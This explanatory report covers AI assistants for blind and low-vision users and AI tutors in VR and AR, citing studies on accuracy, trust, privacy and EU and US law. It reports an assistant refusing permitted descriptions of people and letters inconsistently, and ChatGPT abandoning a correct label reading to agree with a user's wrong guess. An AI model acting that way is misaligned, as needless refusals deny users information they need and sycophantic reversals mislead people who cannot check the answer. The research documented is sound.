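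Human helpers remain useful because they can ask what the caller wants to know and keep correcting the camera's aim. Be My AI often gives a long answer instead of the detail the user needs, according to a University of Maryland study reported in *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026). One participant in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025) never fully trusted the AI because, in their experience, human descriptions were nearly always more accurate. But volunteers are not always available, and Aira, a service with trained agents, can cost about $65 a month.

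### How often the answers are wrong

In the diary study, 92% of the app's one-sentence opening descriptions contained nothing invented. The app did much worse on follow-up questions. Of the 549 that participants' photos could answer, it got 57% fully right, gave false information in reply to 22% and declined to answer 11%. Among the questions it did answer, 26% of its replies contained something false.

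Printed text caused the most trouble. The app gave a relevant answer to 118 of the 156 questions about text, and 54 of those answers (46%) contained an error. Many errors were small and plausible, such as a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg or the wrong cooking time. When participants asked where something was, about a third of the app's replies gave the wrong position. The app also told one participant that a cheese had no blue mould, but a friend nearby could see some.

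Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and fewer than 7% of ratings were low. The low ratings mostly came from people who had noticed a mistake, such as one who was told the wrong location for a button on a car stereo. A high rating may therefore mean only that the user didn't notice an error, such as a wrong dose stated confidently.

Today's models probably read labels better than the 2024 version of GPT-4o. But their accuracy still depends on the photo, and a blind person can't see whether a label is blurred, upside down or half out of the frame. When text was unreadable, the app in the diary study tended to output a guess instead of prompting the user for another picture.

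Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often blamed minor AI errors on their own aim or lighting. That is a reasonable guess, since bad photos do cause errors, but it means they may keep trusting a model that also misreads good photos.

### Live video and walking

Live video should solve part of this problem, because the user can move the camera while talking to the assistant. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, had eight blind and low-vision people try ChatGPT's live video on objects, rooms and outdoor routes. It worked well when the object was still and clearly in view. ChatGPT correctly identified which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa, and told one man how to tilt a wrapper to reduce the glare.

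ChatGPT failed when people needed it to monitor a scene continuously. It told one participant it would speak when it could see the label on a spice bottle, but stayed silent as the participant turned the bottle all the way round. Another participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before it answered yes. A blind user may take silence to mean that the object isn't there or that the path is clear.

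Some answers came from general knowledge instead of the picture. ChatGPT suggested that the umbrella was in a bed, but the room had no bed. It told a woman facing a wooden door that the lift should be behind it. When she asked why, it said it had assumed so from typical building layouts. It also told people to read labels or look for signs themselves.

ChatGPT's directions were mostly wrong or unclear, and its cheerful tone made this worse. It told people they were nearly there when it had misled them. One participant worried about hearing such encouragement just before stepping off an edge.

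Tests on recorded video point to the same weaknesses. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 47 hours of footage, 44 of them from visually impaired people's own videos. In one task, models had to warn of hazards such as steps and scooters before the person reached them, and otherwise stay silent. They did worse at this than at answering questions or guiding someone through a task. In an example from *PAVE* (2026), the tactile paving (the raised surface that blind people follow with a cane or their feet) turned right, but several models told the user to go straight ahead. The best models in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) answered only 63–64% of spatial questions correctly, though newer models may do better.

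A correct warning can also come too late. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sighted by Default*, interviewed 15 blind and low-vision people in China. Ten said delays could cause failure or injury when things around them were moving. One wanted obstacle warnings accurate to half a second, the time it takes to walk about 70 cm at an ordinary pace. Thirteen struggled with the last few metres of a journey, when satellite navigation announces that they have arrived but can't identify the right one of 20 shop doors. An assistant could help a lot there, and a mistake would usually do less harm than one at a kerb.

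Makers warn against relying on these tools for mobility. ChatGPT's video mode displayed a message telling people not to use it for live navigation or for decisions affecting their health or safety. But Chang and colleagues found that the message disappeared quickly and that screen readers, which read a display aloud, could not read it. Blind users who rely on screen readers were therefore likely to miss it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that Be My Eyes had told users not to rely on Be My AI for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. Researchers in the diary study told participants not to base critical decisions on their app, but participants still asked it about medicines and allergens.

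Several participants in Chang and colleagues' study combined the descriptions with their existing skills. One woman with some sight found an entrance by walking towards the bright area ChatGPT had mentioned and listening for people coming through the door. In hallways, people with canes seldom asked about obstacles and asked mainly about signs and lifts, which a cane can't find. This is sensible, because a wrong answer about a sign wastes their time but they can still find steps with the cane.

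### Checking an answer without sight

Blind users have several ways to check an answer, and each leaves some errors undetected:

| Check | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | An answer that changes between attempts | The model may repeat its mistake or agree with the user's guess |
| Changing the angle or light | Errors due to glare, blur or a cropped label | The user can't see whether the new photo is better |
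| Touch, smell or hearing | A wrong shape, spoiled food, a door that isn't there | Printed text and colours have no feel or smell |
| A second app | Errors that only one model makes | Both may misread the same photo, or disagree without showing which is right |
| A sighted person | Most errors | It takes time, and someone else sees the content |

Asking again is the easiest way to check an answer, but it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In Chang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT correctly identified two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit. When the user asked whether they might be peppermint citrus, it changed its answer, then insisted that the label read peppermint citrus. She next asked a neutral question, "What does the label say?", but her earlier guess was still part of the conversation. Asking in a new conversation, without the guess, would have been a better test.

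Taking more photos can also leave the answer uncertain. In an interview for *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Ide and colleagues, 2025), one woman described using AI to read a pregnancy test. The answer was positive several times, then negative after she took more photos, and she was relieved. But the last answer was not necessarily correct, and people who stop checking once they get the result they want will sometimes accept a wrong one.

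People check AI answers more when the stakes are higher. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools when reading medicine labels and medical reports. Some beginners trusted the system from the start, and one participant accepted the text it read from a package because they assumed the app would not invent information. One person in the diary study gradually stopped comparing answers after the app had been right many times, so they would be less likely to catch a rare mistake.

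Many of these checks take so long that users may have forgotten the exact wording by the time they finish. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) also cites research in which blind people who believed an object recogniser were almost as certain of its wrong answers as of its right ones. Their confidence therefore does little to help them decide which answers to check.

### Showing disagreement and uncertainty

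An app can compare descriptions from several models for the user. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every picture three times. Another model split the nine descriptions into single claims, grouped the claims about the same thing, and summarised where the descriptions agreed and disagreed. If the descriptions differed on whether a table was marble or glass, the user heard both versions.

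Fifteen blind people, some with light perception, then looked for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult pictures. Each person got one description for three pictures, all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined version for the last three.

| What people received | Claims flagged per picture | Correct flags on false or speculative claims | True claims wrongly flagged | Perceived reliability, out of 7 |
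|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| All nine descriptions | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined version | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

People with the combined version correctly flagged five times as many claims as people with one description, and a smaller share of their flags were mistaken. Part of the increase may have come from nine descriptions containing more false claims to find than one does. The experiment also didn't test whether people made better decisions, only whether they suspected errors. For example, someone who learns that two models disagree about a dose knows not to take the pill yet but still doesn't know the correct dose.

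Agreement among models can also mislead users. One participant felt "pretty secure" about details that appeared in every model's description, but a smudge that makes a 3 look like an 8 could cause all three models to misread it. Some participants also distrusted details that appeared in only one description, even when they were true. Comparing models also reduces privacy, since three companies receive the picture instead of one.

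Stating uncertainty avoids that problem. Participants who were given only one description took words like "appears" as a sign that it was unreliable. One participant judged a description very reliable because it had no such words, but it was among those with the most factual errors. Cautious wording therefore helps only if the model uses it when it is likely to be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues built a live assistant that states high-confidence information, adds a warning to important but uncertain information, and leaves out the rest. It also keeps its answers short and focused on the user's goal. In a test with nine people, tasks took an average of 92 seconds with the new system and 117 with the Chinese assistant Doubao. Participants trusted the new system more, but its success rate was the same as Doubao's, so the extra trust was not clearly deserved. Leaving out uncertain information is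 also risky when it concerns a step the user could trip on. It would be safer for the assistant to mention every possible hazard, however uncertain, and leave out only uncertain details about things like furniture and decoration.

### Private content in the picture

A blind person has to show a bank letter to someone to have it read. In the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 91 of the 551 diary entries contained sensitive content, such as medical or financial details or people's faces. Meta's contractors may review pictures that wearers share with its assistant. Sighted wearers can avoid this by reading their own post, but many blind wearers own the glasses so that they can have their post read to them.

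The 21 people Sharma and colleagues interviewed differed in whom they trusted. One used AI to understand her mammogram report because she liked keeping it private. Another took medical records only to family or to Aira's agents, who sign confidentiality agreements. A third, who needed help with tax documents at night, trusted AI less than her family but more than a volunteer. For these people, AI can increase privacy, because the alternative is often a person they know. A company is a more distant risk than a mother or neighbour, who will remember a letter she reads and may ask about it.

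The risk can still be serious. One man would not let AI process a photo of himself at an expensive restaurant, even at a friend's birthday, because he feared he could lose his disability benefits. He had no evidence that an app would report him, but he could not find out where the photo would go.

Blind users may also share private details by accident. Several people used AI to check photos for underwear, a child or a flat number before posting them. This keeps those details off social media but sends them to the AI company. *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?* (2026) points out that tools for detecting nudity, documents or bystanders exist for sighted people, but developers have not adapted them for people who can't see the warning.

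Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that an assistant should tell users when it detects an address and how to move the camera to leave it out. In an app like theirs, where the model runs on a server, that warning would come after the picture had left the phone. A small detector on the phone or glasses could warn the user before the picture is sent: "There is a letter on the left. Send it, crop it out or cancel?" Participants in Sharma and colleagues' study also wanted on-device processing, redaction and guarantees that companies would not keep their pictures.

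Such a detector would have to take the user's question into account. A warning about a bank letter is useful when someone asks about a mug next to it, but a nuisance when they have asked about the letter. Automatically covering account numbers would prevent the user from getting one they needed.

Missed objects are the harder problem. VisGuardian, the headset filter, missed nearly half of the sensitive objects in its tests. A sighted user might notice a letter the filter failed to cover, but a blind user who heard no warning could reasonably conclude that the picture was safe. The app should therefore say that it found nothing private, not that the picture contains nothing private.

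### Describing other people

A sighted person who walks into a room can see roughly how many people are there, how old they are and whether they look friendly. Blind people who want the same information argue that an assistant that withholds it leaves them knowing less than sighted people. One of Sharma and colleagues' participants complained that descriptions such as "two people" left out gender, skin tone and which friend was on the left. Users of Be My AI in *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) valued descriptions of people's gender, hair, apparent age and ethnicity.

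Refusals in the diary study were also inconsistent. The app refused to tell one participant about gender or eye colour but described others' appearance. It read out one man's letter, including details of his salary, but refused to read another person's. Someone accidentally got round a refusal by misspelling the request. Rules that depend so much on wording make the app less useful and don't reliably protect anyone.

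Bystanders have good reasons to object as well. A model can get gender or age wrong, as eight participants in *Beyond Visual Perception* found, and a blind user may then address a stranger incorrectly. One participant suggested "a woman with grey hair" instead of "an older woman", which describes what is visible and lets the listener infer her age. Bystanders may also object more to a company receiving their picture than to a blind person knowing they are there.

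Most of this conflict is about storing images and naming people, not describing them. An assistant can say that two people are sitting by the window and one is waving without computing a faceprint, which is the step that makes biometric law apply. For a photo of friends, it could describe their clothes and let the user work out the names from knowing who was there. If the company also deleted the picture immediately, the bystander would lose little more privacy than they do when a sighted person looks at them. This would not be enough for a blind person who wants to know which colleague has just come in. The fairest basis for identifying that colleague is their consent to being recognized.

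Calls in Germany to ban AI glasses have made the conflict more pressing. In *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt* ("Meta has not developed an aid for the blind"), Koever (2026) contrasts those calls with the help that visually impaired people get from the glasses in daily life. An exception for blind wearers would preserve that help, but they might have to prove their disability to strangers. One of Chang and colleagues' participants said nobody really wants others to know they can't see.

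Glasses already spare blind people some unwanted attention. One of Sharma and colleagues' participants said holding up a phone to read the number of an approaching bus made people think he was photographing them. Another made a shop employee suspicious by repeatedly photographing a medicine bottle. Glasses make this less awkward because their camera is hard to notice, which is also why they worry bystanders. A blind wearer also can't see someone shake their head or turn away from the lens, so a bystander who objects has to say so aloud.

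## AI tutors in virtual and augmented reality

Generative models now play tutors, patients and historical figures in lessons, and label real objects for people learning a language. Students can learn from such tutors, but may not know enough about the subject to notice a mistake. There is little evidence on how often tutors in headsets are wrong, or on whether a lifelike tutor makes wrong answers more convincing.

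### How a talking tutor works

A talking tutor turns speech into text, uses an AI model to generate a reply and speaks it, much as the assistant on AI glasses does. Before the model replies, the software may search a collection of documents for relevant passages. The model receives these with the question and a description of its role, such as a chemistry teacher or a patient with chest pain. Animation software then moves the avatar's lips and hands to match the spoken reply.

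An early error carries through to the tutor's response. If speech recognition turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the model may do the calculation correctly and still give the student a wrong answer.

*The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) describes a life-size talking avatar of Theodore Roosevelt at his presidential library. The avatar appears on an LED wall, but one in a headset could work the same way. The system draws on about 300,000 records, such as letters and photographs. Software divides their text into short passages and retrieves those closest in meaning to a visitor's question. The avatar says a few words to fill the pause while the search runs.

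Roosevelt died in 1919, so the system answers questions about the present by looking for a historical parallel. For a question about technology companies, for example, it could use what he wrote about railway monopolies. Even if every letter it uses is genuine, the opinion of technology companies it attributes to him is a guess. A pupil who hears the answer in the first person can't easily tell which parts Roosevelt wrote.

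A tutor can also use information about what the learner is doing. In VR this is easy, because the software placed every object in the scene and tracks which one the learner is holding or looking at. In AR, the system has to recognise real objects. *VocabulARy 2.0* (Trajkovska, Kljun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects objects in a room and makes bilingual flashcards for them. The learner describes a personal association with a word, and the system generates a 3D model of it to place beside the object as a memory aid. If the system misidentifies the object, the learner may memorise the wrong word.

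Some prototypes skip the difficult step of recognising objects. In *ConversAR* (2025), learners practised a language by talking with AI characters about nearby objects. The Quest 3 did not give the app camera images, so a researcher entered the list of objects beforehand. A "Detecting Environment..." message suggested to participants that the headset had found them. Such a test can show whether people like the conversations, but not whether the system would name the objects correctly.

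### Learning, motivation and trust

Bakhtiari, Suriano and Grasso (2026) gave 48 university students 40 minutes to learn the basics of AI in *AI avatars in education*. Half talked to a human-like avatar that used GPT-4o on a computer screen, and half studied the same topics alone online. In a 20-question test afterwards, the avatar group averaged 10.6 correct answers and the other group 8.9. With so few students, the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to about three questions. The avatar group also rated their own English higher (68% called it advanced or fluent, compared with 44%), which may explain part of the difference.

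On a scale from −18 to 18, students' motivation fell by 1.2 points in the group with the avatar and by 4.4 points in the group without it. The avatar may have limited the fall. The study didn't measure trust. It also didn't compare the avatar with a text chatbot, so any benefit could have come from the avatar's face and voice or simply from being able to ask questions.

King, Flores and colleagues (2026) compared a headset with a chatbot in *Comparing Text-Based and Virtual Reality–Based Approaches for AI-Enhanced Instruction*. They taught 23 students an 18-step procedure for helping children with developmental disabilities to ask for things instead of hitting or hurting themselves. All the students watched the same videos, then 12 practised with a virtual child in a headset and 11 typed to a child simulated by GPT-4o. The child in the headset followed a script, so the study tested VR practice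 more than generative AI in VR.

Students who had practised in VR completed 80% of the steps in a VR test, compared with 70% for the chatbot group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a text test, the VR group completed 63% and the chatbot group 82%. Each test ended at the first mistake, so a student who made an early mistake lost credit for every later step. Confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups. The sample is too small to show that the two methods are equally good, and no student was tested with a real child. But the results give little support to the idea that students need a headset to learn a physical procedure.

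A third study, *Exploring LLM-Powered Role and Action-Switching Pedagogical Agents for History Education* (2025), divided 84 people among four versions of a generative history tutor in VR. The tutor could change its role, its gestures, both or neither to suit the conversation. People rated it as more trustworthy and more expert when it changed roles, and as more human and more expert when it changed gestures. Neither feature affected motivation. The project's website, *Adaptive Pedagogical Agents for VR History Learning*, reports that changing roles also improved factual learning, but lists no such gain from gestures. Gestures may therefore make a tutor seem more expert without improving learning.

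Students may trust one AI tutor most but be more motivated by another. In *From Robots to Creatures* (2025), people in VR lessons found a flying robot the most credible tutor, while cute creatures motivated them more but caused some distraction. A developer who picks the tutor students like best might therefore pick one that distracts them from the lesson. Participants remembered most when the lesson combined text and audio.

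Actors usually play patients for medical students, but they are expensive and not always available, according to *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). *GenAI-Supported Virtual Patients in Health Care Education*, a review of 15 studies, found that 14 measured participants' opinions of the generated patient and 11 measured some kind of learning. Generated patients are hard to judge because real patients also forget doses and describe symptoms badly, so a model's invention can pass for realism. False feedback after the consultation is probably a greater risk, because the student may repeat a mistake that the system praised.

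### How often tutors are wrong

The best figure for factual errors comes from text tutoring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors checked messages drafted by Google's LearnLM before pupils saw them. The tutors found factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, or about 0.14%. One draft misstated the number a pupil had given as an answer, and another contained a stray Chinese word.

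At that rate, a class of 30 pupils who each received 30 messages in a lesson would still get about one wrong message. The true rate may be higher, because the tutors could have missed some errors. An AI tutor in a headset can also mishear a question or misidentify an object, and few studies seem to have measured how often this happens.

Some errors are much more harmful than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. In one case, the model added birds and fish to a question about owners of cats and dogs, which a student would notice immediately. In six other cases, it explained when to use two measures of correlation but omitted that one of them, Spearman's, also suits ranked data. A student could learn that incomplete explanation and use it for years.

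### Whether people believe a lifelike tutor more

The largest relevant experiment was about shopping rather than lessons. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) assigned 576 people in the United States to talk to one of four avatars about sustainability, type to a chatbot, or have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, simulations of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an ordinary woman. The avatars and the chatbot all had the same facts. Participants then chose between products with more and less packaging in four categories.

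People who talked to an avatar chose 0.4 to 0.6 more low-packaging products, out of four, than people who used the chatbot. The chatbot had no more effect than having no conversation. The fairest comparison is between the chatbot and the ordinary woman avatar, because neither had a famous identity or a special persuasive strategy. People who talked to that avatar chose 0.4 more low-packaging products than chatbot users, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.7.

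This is good evidence that a talking figure can influence people more than text, but the avatar conditions added a face, a voice and spoken questions together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The choices were also hypothetical. No version significantly changed people's support for climate policy or their denial of climate harms, and differences in how credible people found the avatars did not explain the general effect. The avatars may have influenced choices without making people believe more of what they heard.

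Other results are mixed on whether people trust more human-like agents more. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), average trust was slightly lower with a virtual human (7.05 out of 10) than with a voice alone (7.5). *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review, describes a study in which people trusted realistic virtual humans more than abstract ones in VR, but not on a flat screen. *Medical students’ perceptions of AI-based feedback and feedforward on communication skills* reports that students who found an avatar more human-like also rated its feedback as more trustworthy. The correlation was modest, and students who liked the system may have rated everything about it highly.

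Students may therefore believe a lifelike tutor in a headset more than the same words on a screen, but this is not established. Researchers could test it directly by planting errors in a lesson, giving that lesson to separate groups of students as text, as speech, through an avatar on a screen or through an avatar in a headset, and counting how many errors each group accepted. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

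### Why beginners miss errors

Students often need the knowledge a lesson is meant to teach in order to recognise a wrong explanation. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports a study in which Tiffany Li and colleagues planted factual errors in a statistics chatbot. The 177 learners could consult a textbook and search engines, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems. On average, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

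In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, learners who encountered chatbot errors answered 25–30% of the related practice problems correctly, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made no errors. The abstract calls the study a quasi-experiment, which usually means that the groups were not fully randomised. Other differences between the groups may therefore have contributed to the gap, though at 30 percentage points or more it is hard to dismiss.

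Many learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That works for experts, but beginners may know too little to notice a conflict. Others assumed that the chatbot was right because it sounded confident. School pupils may be especially likely to do this. *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning CSP* (2026) found that pupils in a computer science course trusted chat agents more than web search results, and suggests that this may be partly because schools teach them to evaluate the two differently.

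Noticing one error may not make people more careful about the next. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people often resisted an assistant's false claims. But without feedback confirming that the claims were false, they were as likely to trust the assistant later as people whose assistant had told the truth. A headset makes it harder for students to check an AI tutor's claims, because they may have to leave the lesson or take the headset off to open a textbook.

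### Testing the remedies

Tying a tutor's answers to approved material gives the model a better source than its memory. This can also raise trust, as participants in *LearnMate^2* (2026) reported, but that helps only if accuracy rises too. Material described as approved may not have been fully checked. Wang and colleagues call the Roosevelt collection a verified corpus, but AI transcribes the documents, and records that no curator has reviewed stay in the search index. If the AI misreads a handwritten word, the tutor could present the error as Roosevelt's own words. A school could avoid this by letting the tutor search only reviewed pages, although the tutor would then have to say "I don't know" more often.

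Visible sources let students check an AI tutor's answers, but many students may not check. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed 26 people the evidence for each claim an AI made about research papers. They trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface, but did not rely on it significantly less. In VR, a tutor could show the relevant textbook page so the student wouldn't have to search for it, but the student would still need to understand the page well enough to notice if the tutor had misread it.

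A general warning that an AI tutor can make mistakes has uncertain value. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) studied 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo who learned algebra from a cartoon fox. Pupils who read that the fox could make mistakes asked for more hints than the others (1.09 per step compared with 0.75), but made about as many errors. The fox followed fixed rules and was never wrong, so the experiment couldn't test whether the warning helps pupils catch a tutor's mistakes. Asking a fallible tutor for more hints could also expose pupils to more errors.

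Changing how the tutor answers may help more. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that shorter answers helped learners detect logical errors. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Some learners may respond to constant doubt by abandoning the tutor without turning to a better source.

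Teacher review works well for material prepared in advance. Teachers interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) said they used AI to write content that they could check before pupils saw it. The UK tutors also checked live messages before pupils saw them, but nobody can review a spoken reply that has to start within a second or two. For conversations in a headset, a teacher could approve the source material beforehand and read a sample of transcripts afterwards. Reading transcripts would catch a repeated error, but only after some pupils had heard it.

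Exercises in spotting mistakes address the beginner's problem more directly. Steinbach (2025) gave learners feedback that contained hallucinations. They learned even when all the feedback was wrong, apparently because they noticed inaccuracies and spent longer on it. Learners who already knew more were better at recognising the errors. This suggests that a teacher should explain the basics first, then ask pupils to find planted errors in the AI tutor's answers, and then tell them which answers were wrong. Without that last step, pupils may still trust the tutor as much as before. Tiffany Li similarly suggests saving chatbots for later in a course, when students have some knowledge to check the answers against.

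### What a lesson records

Besides a pupil's answers, a headset can record what they looked at before answering, how long they hesitated, how their hands moved and what they said. *Examining the Role of LLM-Driven Interactions on Attention and Cognitive Engagement* (2025) tracked students' gaze in a virtual classroom with an AI teacher and AI classmates, and found that they looked at the lesson material in a more focused way when the AI classmates asked questions. Such data is useful for designing lessons, but a stored record could remain linked to a child for years. Researchers have used eye movements during reading to screen for dyslexia, so a gaze record could suggest a condition that a family has not disclosed.

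*Exploring the Integration of Extended Reality and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Hossain, Sommer and Adib, 2025) proposes an engineering course in VR that would log students' decisions, response times and test scores, then use them to choose the next exercise. The proposal includes encryption and access controls, which would help keep outsiders from reading the records but would not limit what the university or its suppliers could infer from them.

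Consent procedures can also be vague about where data goes. King and colleagues sent no names to OpenAI and switched off its data-sharing settings, but their consent procedure did not specifically mention that students' typed answers would go to the company. Those students were adults, and a child is even less likely to realise that talking to a virtual patient may send their words to several companies.

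### What the EU AI Act bans and regulates

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools, universities and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and movement. The Commission also interprets the exceptions narrowly, so monitoring pupils' general wellbeing would not qualify.

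| What the software does | Position under the Act and the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Infers from a pupil's face or gaze that they are bored or not paying attention | Banned |
| Records which part of a virtual heart the pupil looks at | Outside the ban if it infers no emotion |
| Infers frustration from the words a pupil types | Outside the ban, because the words are not biometric data |
| Detects emotions in role-play practice for trainee teachers | Allowed if the results can't affect marks or qualifications |
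| Detects emotions in a language app that someone uses privately | Outside the ban, unless a school or university requires the app |

A VR tutor may record that a pupil looked away from a valve for 20 seconds and repeat the instruction, but labelling the pupil "uninterested" from the same data is probably illegal. An inspector would therefore have to examine what the software computes as well as what the headset collects.

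The Act allows AI grading but classes it as high-risk. The high-risk category covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a student learns next, as well as AI that decides on admissions or monitors exams for cheating. An AI Roosevelt that only answers questions would probably not be high-risk. The course that Hossain and colleagues propose probably would be in the EU, because it uses performance to decide whether students move on or repeat a stage.

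Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and allow human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Under that timetable, schools can buy a grading system this year that does not meet the requirements. The GDPR already restricts important decisions that software makes without human involvement, so a teacher should still be able to review and change an important mark.

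### Children's and school data in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's ban on emotion recognition in schools. Its main protections come from two older privacy laws. One of them, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal data online from children under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to companies that know a user is under 13.

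The Federal Trade Commission strengthened the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now expressly covers biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, face templates and gait patterns. A gaze record linked to a child's account can also count as personal data. Companies may not keep children's data indefinitely, and the Commission says they need separate parental consent to give it to another company for AI training.

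Schools can consent on parents' behalf under the Commission's long-standing guidance, but only if the company uses the data for the school's educational purposes. A supplier therefore can't rely on the school's consent to use recordings of pupils to develop a commercial product. The Commission considered writing school consent into the 2025 rule but decided not to.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers education records at schools and universities that receive federal education funding. To disclose identifiable records, these institutions generally need consent from a parent, or from the student once the student turns 18 or enters higher education. But they can share records without consent with a supplier that does work staff would otherwise do, stays under the institution's direct control and uses the data only for that work. A stored VR session linked to a named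 student could qualify as an education record. Families can't sue under FERPA, and its main sanction is the loss of federal funds.

A 15-year-old who uses a VR tutor at home, without a school's involvement, is too old for COPPA and is not covered by FERPA. What happens to the recordings then depends mainly on state law, general consumer protection law and the company's own terms.
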